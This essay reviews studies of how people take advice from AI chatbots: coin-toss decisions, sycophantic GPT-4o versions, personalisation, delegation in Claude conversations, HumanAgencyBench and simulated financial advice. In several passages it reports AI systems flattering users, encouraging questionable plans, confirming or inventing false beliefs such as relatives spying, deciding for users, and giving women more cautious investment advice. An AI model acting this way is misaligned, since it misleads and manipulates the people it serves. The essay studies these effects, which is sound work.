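Steven Levitt's coin-toss experiment shows that people can benefit from following random advice. People who couldn't decide whether to make a change, such as quitting a job or ending a relationship, tossed a virtual coin on a website. Heads meant making the change, and tails meant leaving things as they were. They didn't have to follow the result, but people who got heads were more likely to make the change. When the decision was important, they were also happier six months later, on average, than people who got tails.

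Chance decided who got heads, so the result had nothing to do with who ought to quit, and the heads and tails groups were alike to begin with. The most likely explanation is that changing was better on average for people who were on the fence. They had been too cautious, and the coin toss led some of them to act.

A little algebra shows why this matters for AI. Let $g$ be how much better off a person would be if they made a change than if they didn't, and let $r$ be 1 if an adviser recommends the change and 0 if it doesn't. If everyone obeys, the average gain compared with nobody changing anything is

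$$E[rg] = E[r]\,E[g] + \mathrm{Cov}(r, g)$$

The first term on the right depends only on how often the adviser recommends change and how much change helps on average. The second, the covariance, is positive if the adviser tends to recommend change to the people who would gain most from it, and zero if the advice comes from a coin flip.

Suppose change improves people's lives by 1 point on average. Using a coin flip to decide whom to advise to change would produce an average gain of 0.5 points. A chatbot that recommended change to a random 80 per cent of people would produce a gain of 0.8, more than the coin, without using any information about them. To test whether an AI has any judgement, researchers would have to compare it with a coin weighted to recommend change as often as the AI does.

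Levitt's result gives some support to the intermediate conclusion, because if people make a predictable mistake, even a simple system could correct it. But his participants had volunteered because they couldn't decide. An AI that relied on his study to tell everyone to quit their jobs would give bad advice to people with good reasons to stay.

### Who do people ask next time?

The *Science* study by Cheng and colleagues had no neutral reply for comparison. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues added one in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (2026), which followed people for three weeks. They randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to four groups. People in three groups each had 12 conversations with a version of GPT-4o that agreed with them, stayed neutral or challenged them, depending on their group. The fourth group had no conversations. The topics involved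 questionable plans, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so that uncritical agreement could cause some harm.

People who talked to the agreeable version felt better after each conversation than people who talked to the neutral one, and intended more strongly to act on what it said. But over the three weeks they were slightly less satisfied with their dealings with other people (5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70), even though they spent just as much time with others. The researchers attribute this to people judging others against the AI. People in the agreeable group felt almost as well understood by it as by the people in their lives, and were almost as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to close friends and family.

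These effects are small, and the three versions of the AI did not differ in their effect on people's general emotional well-being. We also can't tell from the study whether anyone's friendship or sleep suffered because the agreeable version had encouraged a bad plan.

In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three versions without labels and chose one to continue with. Most (54.6 per cent) chose the agreeable one. They tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. This is a practical difficulty for Premise 4, because people who pick the adviser that makes them feel understood may hand the task to a worse one.

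Personalising an AI adviser changed surprisingly little in *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study in which 992 people talked to an AI about relationships every day for five days. One version had no information about them, another kept a memory of their earlier conversations, and a third had a summary of their answers to a long questionnaire. People noticed the difference, but they felt no closer to the versions that had information about them. In a separate test, they were also no more likely to accept impossible suggestions from those versions.

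After the first conversation, people were less willing to take advice from the personalised versions than from the non-personalised one. In the British trial, however, personal details raised the share who followed the advice from 73.6 to 77.7 per cent. The instructions to personalise replies may explain the first result, since the version with a memory had those instructions on the first day but nothing stored yet. Between them, the studies gave the systems only a questionnaire and a few chats, so neither tests whether a system could learn Ana's weights from ten years of her messages, as a defender of Premise 3 might hope.

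By the end of the five days, people were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking an acquaintance, a friend or an expert. With two of the three versions, they had also become less comfortable asking other people. Every group had used AI, so we can't tell how much of that change AI caused. But *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar shift when people looked for emotional support. Over 28 days of daily conversations, 981 people came to prefer AI more and other people less, but only when the conversations turned personal.

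Harari predicted that people would drift into relying on algorithms, and these results are roughly what we would expect to see in the first few weeks. If Ana came to rely on AI, she could lose practice at deciding. She could also miss finding out what her parents want, which she would learn by asking them about the two jobs.

### How often do people hand over their judgement?

Volunteers in a trial talk to an AI because researchers have asked them to. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked at what people do without being asked, in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude. To protect users' privacy, they had language models classify the conversations and summarise groups of similar ones. They looked for three patterns:

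- **Distorted beliefs:** Claude confirms something false or makes it up, for example by agreeing that a user's relatives are spying on them.
- **Distorted value judgements:** the user leaves moral verdicts to Claude, such as whether a boyfriend is a bad person.
- **Distorted actions:** the user leaves personal decisions to Claude, or sends a partner messages that Claude has written word for word.

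The models rated each conversation's potential for each pattern on a scale from none to severe. The potential for distorted beliefs was severe in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Severe ratings for the other two patterns were rarer, between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe rating for at least one pattern, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software, the most common subject.

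The word "potential" matters because a transcript rarely shows what someone values or what they did next. So the researchers also looked for signs that something had gone wrong. In 0.018 per cent of conversations, or about 270, users appeared to have acted against their own values on Claude's guidance. Some had sent a message that Claude wrote and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The true number is probably higher, since people who regret a message may not tell the chatbot.

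To learn what users thought, Sharma and colleagues examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three patterns got a larger share of thumbs up than average. The share was well below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values, often by saying they regretted it. But the share was above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief, presumably because they didn't know it was false. People who rate their conversations may differ from those who don't, and nobody knows how these users would have rated a more cautious reply.

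This study also bears on Premise 4, because it shows that a small share of people already let an AI make personal choices for them and tend to like it at the time. A defender of the premise could say that some of these people were delegating sensibly. Sharma and colleagues agree that deferring isn't harmful in itself, but they hold that people have to discover their values for themselves, which a defender needn't accept. The regretted messages also don't show that Claude writes worse than its users, whose own messages might have been received even worse. But if part of what matters is choosing one's own words, someone could still complain that "it wasn't me" about a much better message.

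### Do assistants give the decision back?

An assistant can refuse to decide for the user. Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HumanAgencyBench*, tested 25 models on requests to make an important decision, such as whether to quit a job. A language model wrote 500 requests in which an imaginary user promises to act on the answer and gives a reason the model should decide, such as being too stressed to do it. The researchers added the reasons because in early tests the models had consistently left the decision to the user.

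Another model scored every reply out of 10, deducting points for faults listed in advance. The table shows the average score for each developer's models as a percentage of full marks. This percentage measures how well the replies left the decision with the user, not the share of decisions the models handed back.

| Developer | Average score |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 59.5% |
| Google | 42.5% |
| Meta | 30.3% |
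| OpenAI | 26.1% |
| xAI | 17.8% |

Even models from the same developer could score very differently, as OpenAI's o3 (48.8 per cent) and GPT-4.1 (3.5 per cent) did. The typical reply expressed some hesitation but still recommended a course of action. The newest models in the test came out in 2025, and later ones may behave differently.

A low score isn't always a bad sign. If Ana asked which job to take, a model that gave its view and reminded her that the choice was hers would be doing what a good friend does. These cases are harder because the user promises to obey, which turns a recommendation into a decision. Sturgeon and colleagues assume that a model shouldn't accept that role after one short message. That assumption is reasonable, but it is about when Premise 4 applies, so the scores can't be used as evidence against the premise.

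Another part of the benchmark, relevant to Premise 3, tests whether a model helps users pursue an unusual value, such as caring a great deal about palindromes, when they must choose between it and something conventional like money. Anthropic's models, which did best at leaving decisions to the user, did worst at this, scoring 25.1 per cent. A system can leave the choice to Ana and still steer her towards the salary if it assumes that a sensible person would want it.

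### What if people agree on the standard?

Good advice is easier to define when it comes to money. Economists broadly agree that people should save while earning so that they can keep spending in retirement, keep some emergency savings, spread their investments, and move towards safer ones as they age. Researchers from MIT and Stanford used standard economic models of this kind to judge AI's financial advice. MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* (2026) summarizes their working paper.

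Researchers asked 1,000 people to write the messages they would send to an AI if they wanted financial advice. The researchers then simulated the lives of imaginary people from age 22 to 90, including job losses and stock market falls. At each stage, they sent messages written by real people in similar circumstances to ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, and had the imaginary person do what the AI recommended.

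With the advice, the imaginary people came closer to following the economists' recommendations than real people usually do. Most of those over 30 built up a useful reserve, and many retired with more than $1 million. *What AI Tells People Seeking Low-Cost Financial Advice* (Blumberg, 2026) reports that about 40 per cent of the people who wrote the messages had less than $10,000 in savings. But the AI was poor at adjusting people's spending after they lost income, and it had them draw down their savings too slowly in retirement.

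This gives some support to Premise 2, because nobody had designed these models to give financial advice. It also shows that Premise 3 is much easier to test when people agree on a standard. The researchers could say that the AI advised retired people to spend too little, and explain why that was an error. Nobody can yet do the same for advice about whether to live near one's parents.

But the gains come only from simulated people, who followed the advice for decades without panicking when the market fell or lending money to relatives. Blumberg reports that Tim de Silva, the Stanford economist on the team, wants to know how people put AI's advice into practice.

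The results also depended on who was asking. Messages from people who knew little about finance led to nearly $50,000 less wealth at age 60 than messages from people who knew more, even with the same income and investment returns. Messages by women led to nearly $60,000 less than messages by men. About two-thirds of that gap came from differences in wording. Women used words like "family" and "grocery" more often, while men wrote more about "strategy" and "crypto". The rest came from the AI treating men and women differently. When the researchers added "I am a woman" to a message instead of "I am a man", the AI recommended putting less money into shares.

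The researchers can't say whether that was prejudice or a reasonable guess that women, on average, want to take less risk. If Ana would rather have a smaller pension than lie awake worrying about the stock market, advice that leaves her with less money may suit her better. Economists can't calculate how much risk she ought to be willing to take. They need to know how much she is willing to take before they can calculate how much she should invest.
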